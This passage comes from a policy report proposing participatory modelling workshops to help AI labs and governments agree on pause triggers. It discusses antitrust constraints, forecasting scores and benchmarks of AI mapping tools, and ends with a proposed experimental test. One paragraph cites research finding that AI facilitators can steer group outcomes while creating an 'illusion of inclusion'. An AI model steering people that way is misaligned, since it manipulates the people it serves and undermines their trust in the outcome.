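- *Trust and rules:* belief that rivals will hold back, ability to detect cheating, public concern, strictness of rules, and what developers pay for harm they cause.

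Even 15 variables allow 15 × 14 = 210 possible arrows, so the group would have to leave most of them out.

When the group disagrees about a link, it should model each version instead of voting on one. Suppose it can't agree on how much of an American slowdown carries over to China, whether a careful leader makes others more careful, or how well a failed test predicts real danger. Two versions of each link give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 models. If a proposed trigger reduces the danger in all eight, the parties can accept it without settling who is right. If it does so in only five, they know which disagreement to investigate. Ten disputed links would give 1,024 models, so the group should keep only the disputes that change which option comes out best.

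**Simulation.** The members would first play the race as a game and swap roles, as the farmers at Lingmuteychu did. The modellers would then simulate each option, assuming some cheating, much as four of the mackerel states asked ICES to simulate excess catches. They would also show how much each party would give up under each option, measured against at least two baselines, such as present computing power and an equal cap for everyone. The whole process might take six months.

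### What competitors may discuss

American antitrust law would restrict this process from the first meeting. Felstead lists four concerns about collaboration between labs: limits on output, price fixing, dividing up markets and sharing competitively sensitive information. Drawing an arrow to show that a narrow lead reduces testing should carry little antitrust risk. Asking each lab when it will start its next training run would carry much more, and a private agreement to delay models could count as a limit on output.

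The risk is real. Scripps News reports that the September lawsuit against four AI companies concerns possible harm to paid subscribers. Companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's term "moat-digging" implies that the companies want to keep competitors out. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), also doubts the sincerity of companies that seek safety rules and an exemption at the same time (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). A narrower exemption had some support in Congress, where senators tried to add one to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

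Felstead argues that fear of antitrust action can deter useful safety work even when the fear is unfounded. He suggests laws modelled on existing frameworks for sharing information and doing joint research, along with clearer guidance from regulators.

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) favour guidance at most. One points out that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another expects an exemption written by Congress to become obsolete as the technology changes, and doubts that agencies are allowed to weigh safety against competition. That expert cites *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), in which the Supreme Court refused to accept public safety as a defence for a ban on competitive bidding. But at least one expert thinks explicit coordination needs either guidance or an exemption.

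Some critics say the labs can already do a good deal to coordinate on safety. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller identifies several existing routes with different degrees of protection and oversight. Hanley and Rao propose their own way to structure safety talks in the meantime.

The critics are probably right about the workshop itself. Before the labs met, the convener could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge a plan. An antitrust lawyer would attend every session and stop any discussion of prices, customers or release dates. The timing is good because the department and the FTC are revising their guidelines on collaboration between competitors for the first time since 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

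However, a business review letter doesn't prevent private lawsuits, so labs that agreed among themselves to pause would still take a legal risk. The group's proposal avoids part of this problem because it is a recommendation to governments. Governments that liked it could require the pause by law, which is one of the versions Alaga and Schuett consider. A legal requirement would also bind labs that hadn't taken part.

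### Secrets, bluffs and unequal resources

The most useful data for a simulation are often secret, so the group could mostly work with invented companies and wide ranges of values. When it needed real data, a shared auditor could examine several developers' models and report only whether any had crossed the threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest using such an auditor to notify developers of a failed test, and think a third party could also avoid some antitrust concerns. The auditor shouldn't reveal who is ahead, because in the Armstrong race that knowledge can make the leading teams less careful. Extending this arrangement to China would be harder because the parties would first have to agree on an auditor that both governments trusted.

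Delegates might also misstate what they believe. A lab that wants a weak trigger has a reason to call the danger small, and one that wants to slow its rivals has a reason to exaggerate it. The convener could collect private forecasts before anybody knew what obligations would follow from them, including some on questions that events would answer within a year. It could then publish each party's accuracy using the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better:

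*score = (forecast − outcome)²*

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lab that believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 if it says so, and 0.37 if it says 30%. That gives honest forecasters an advantage, but a bad score would hurt a company far less than losing its lead. The group also can't use scores to learn who is right about a disaster that may never happen. Forecasts can make bluffing easier to spot, but the group would still need to test every option against the estimates of the people who disagree most.

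A company with hundreds of researchers could overwhelm a consumer group with evidence and model runs. The convener should therefore give every party the same modelling time, limit the length of submissions and publish objections next to the results. Every party should be able to see and change every assumption. These measures will not make resources equal, and a lab will still know things about its own AI systems that the other parties don't.

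The field could also change faster than the group can revise its model. The causal links will probably stay accurate longer than the numbers. For example, competition will still put pressure on testing next year, even if the lead has halved. Each number should have an expiry date, and the convener should update the numbers every month. The members would meet again only if an update changed which option came out best or a new development invalidated one of the links.

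### AI tools for drafting the map

AI tools could make those revisions much quicker. The workshop *Modeling with AI* takes a group from a list of causes to a working simulation in 90 minutes. *Tackle Rapid Assessment Capturing Systems (TRACS)* combines AI mapping with standard scripts for facilitators, so a client can see a first map early. In *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty* (2026), language models turn a plain description of a problem into a structured model within a few rounds, and then into working code.

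Accuracy depends heavily on the task. *BEAMS* (Metcalf and Schoenberg, 2026) reports tests of modelling tools running on seven language models from Google and Anthropic.

| Task | Tests | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Turn simple sentences into a causal map | 24 | 83–100% |
| Add links to an existing map | 8 | 63–100% |
| Follow instructions about a map's size and contents | 18 | 67–89% |
| Include the causes and effects that experts consider essential | 3 | 0–33% |
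| Explain the errors in a simulation model | 7 | 71–100% |
| Correct the errors in a simulation model | 7 | 0–43% |

The translation tests used made-up nouns, so the tools couldn't rely on what they had learned in training. The tools did far worse when they had to identify what matters in a real system, though there were only three of these tests, so a score of 33% means passing one. Newer language models may do better, but the most expensive models tested weren't consistently the best.

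Findings vary on how well AI can draw causal diagrams. Liu and Keith (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Causal Loop Diagram Generation*, report that with carefully written prompts, AI can draw diagrams comparable in quality to those of experts. An earlier tool found only about 60% of the links in expert-built models, according to Izadbakhsh, Zarinbal and colleagues, in *A Hybrid Methodology to Bridge Expert Insight and AI Reasoning*. The results may depend on how much of the structure is already in the text. Metcalf and Schoenberg advise users to describe the variables and suspected feedback loops in detail, which leaves the tool mainly to organise them.

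Izadbakhsh and colleagues had experts draw their own map of population change before ChatGPT drew another. ChatGPT's first draft contained ambiguous arrows and loops that didn't close. It also attributed falling birth rates mainly to modernisation and gave government policy less weight than the experts did. The team merged the two maps, had ChatGPT check the links against a collection of published research, and sent the result to a panel of specialists. A group mapping the AI race should also draw its own map first. If it started with a language model's draft, it might adopt the most common account of the race in the training data before anyone had offered a different one.

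Another problem, which wouldn't arise in a fishery, is that the companies in the dispute make many of the tools. Metcalf and Schoenberg say that their project hasn't yet implemented tests for bias. The group could have several companies' models draft the same links, then discuss the differences. It could also run a model on its own computers, which would keep confidential material away from the labs. In *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (Leitch, 2026), the best locally run model passed 77% of 53 mapping tests, while cloud models passed 75% to 89%. But it completed only one of eight updates to an existing map, and a map of a fast-changing field would need such updates. On tests that limited the number of links, local models invented extra ones 49% of the time and cloud models 33%.

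A person should still run the meetings. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), an AI facilitator changed what information groups discussed but not what they did with it, and participants found it more distracting than a human. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), an experiment with 414 people, also found AI useful for bringing out information. In half the groups that the AI assisted as a whole, two or three members had access to all the exceptional attributes of the best candidate. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) cites research in which people liked AI facilitators, but the facilitators rarely improved consensus and could steer the outcome while creating an "illusion of inclusion". If rivals later discovered that a competitor's product had steered them, they would have good reason to reject the result.

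### A test that could fail

Researchers can't randomly assign the United States and China to a workshop, so the test proposed here, which is also original to this report, starts with people who work on AI but can't commit their employers. It then moves to groups with real decisions to make.

In the first stage, researchers would recruit 360 people from AI companies, governments and civil society, including people in China, and form 60 mixed groups of six. They would randomly give 20 groups each of these tasks:

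- build a causal map and simulation together;
- use a finished model that outsiders built;
- hold an ordinary facilitated discussion of the same facts.

Every group would get two days and an equally experienced facilitator. The groups given a finished model matter because RAINS helped governments that hadn't built it.

Beforehand, each person would privately estimate the danger of racing, the chance that rivals would slow down if their own side did, and how the other members would answer. They would also say which triggers for a pause they could accept, and make several predictions that could be checked within a year. Afterwards, each group would play a race game for real money, with some players starting ahead. The researchers would repeat the private questions after 3 and 12 months.

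Sixty groups may sound like a lot, but even that number could reliably detect only a large effect. With the usual 5% limit on false alarms and an 80% chance of finding a real difference:

*smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √(2 ÷ groups per task)*

With 20 groups per task, this is about 0.9 standard deviations of the groups' average scores. With five groups, it would be about 1.8, so a pilot as small as the French irrigation experiment could easily miss a useful effect.

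The second stage would use working groups whose conclusions go to companies and governments. The convener would choose ten safety questions, such as when to report an incident or what evaluators may inspect, and pair them by difficulty. In each pair, a coin toss would decide which question's group used joint modelling. If modelling made no difference, it would come out ahead in all five pairs about 3% of the time (1 in 32). With four pairs, the chance would be about 6%, so five is the minimum.

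| Outcome level | After 3 months | After 12 months | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Predict how a simulated race responds to a delay | Repeat with new cases | No better than the discussion groups |
| Agreement in the room | Private support for the same rule, and beliefs about rivals' restraint | Whether both last | People agree in public but not in private, or expect no more restraint from rivals |
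| Formal decision | Written answers to the recommendation | Rules adopted | No more rules than without modelling |
| Implementation | Staff, budgets and access for evaluators | Tests completed, and pauses after failures | Companies adopt rules but don't follow them |
| Change in the risk itself | Probably too early | Serious incidents and near misses, judged by people who don't know which groups used modelling | No fewer than without modelling |

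The first stage can measure only the first two levels. The last row would probably remain inconclusive even in the second stage, because serious incidents are rare and better reporting could make them look more common. A fall in incidents would be encouraging but wouldn't show that the chance of a catastrophe had fallen.

The researchers should publish their criteria for failure before recruiting anyone, and people with no stake in participatory modelling should do the scoring. If groups given a finished model did as well as groups that built one, the case for building it jointly would fail, even if the model itself helped. If players who started ahead held back less after modelling, as some upstream students in France did, the researchers should stop before the second stage. A missing report should count as no effect.
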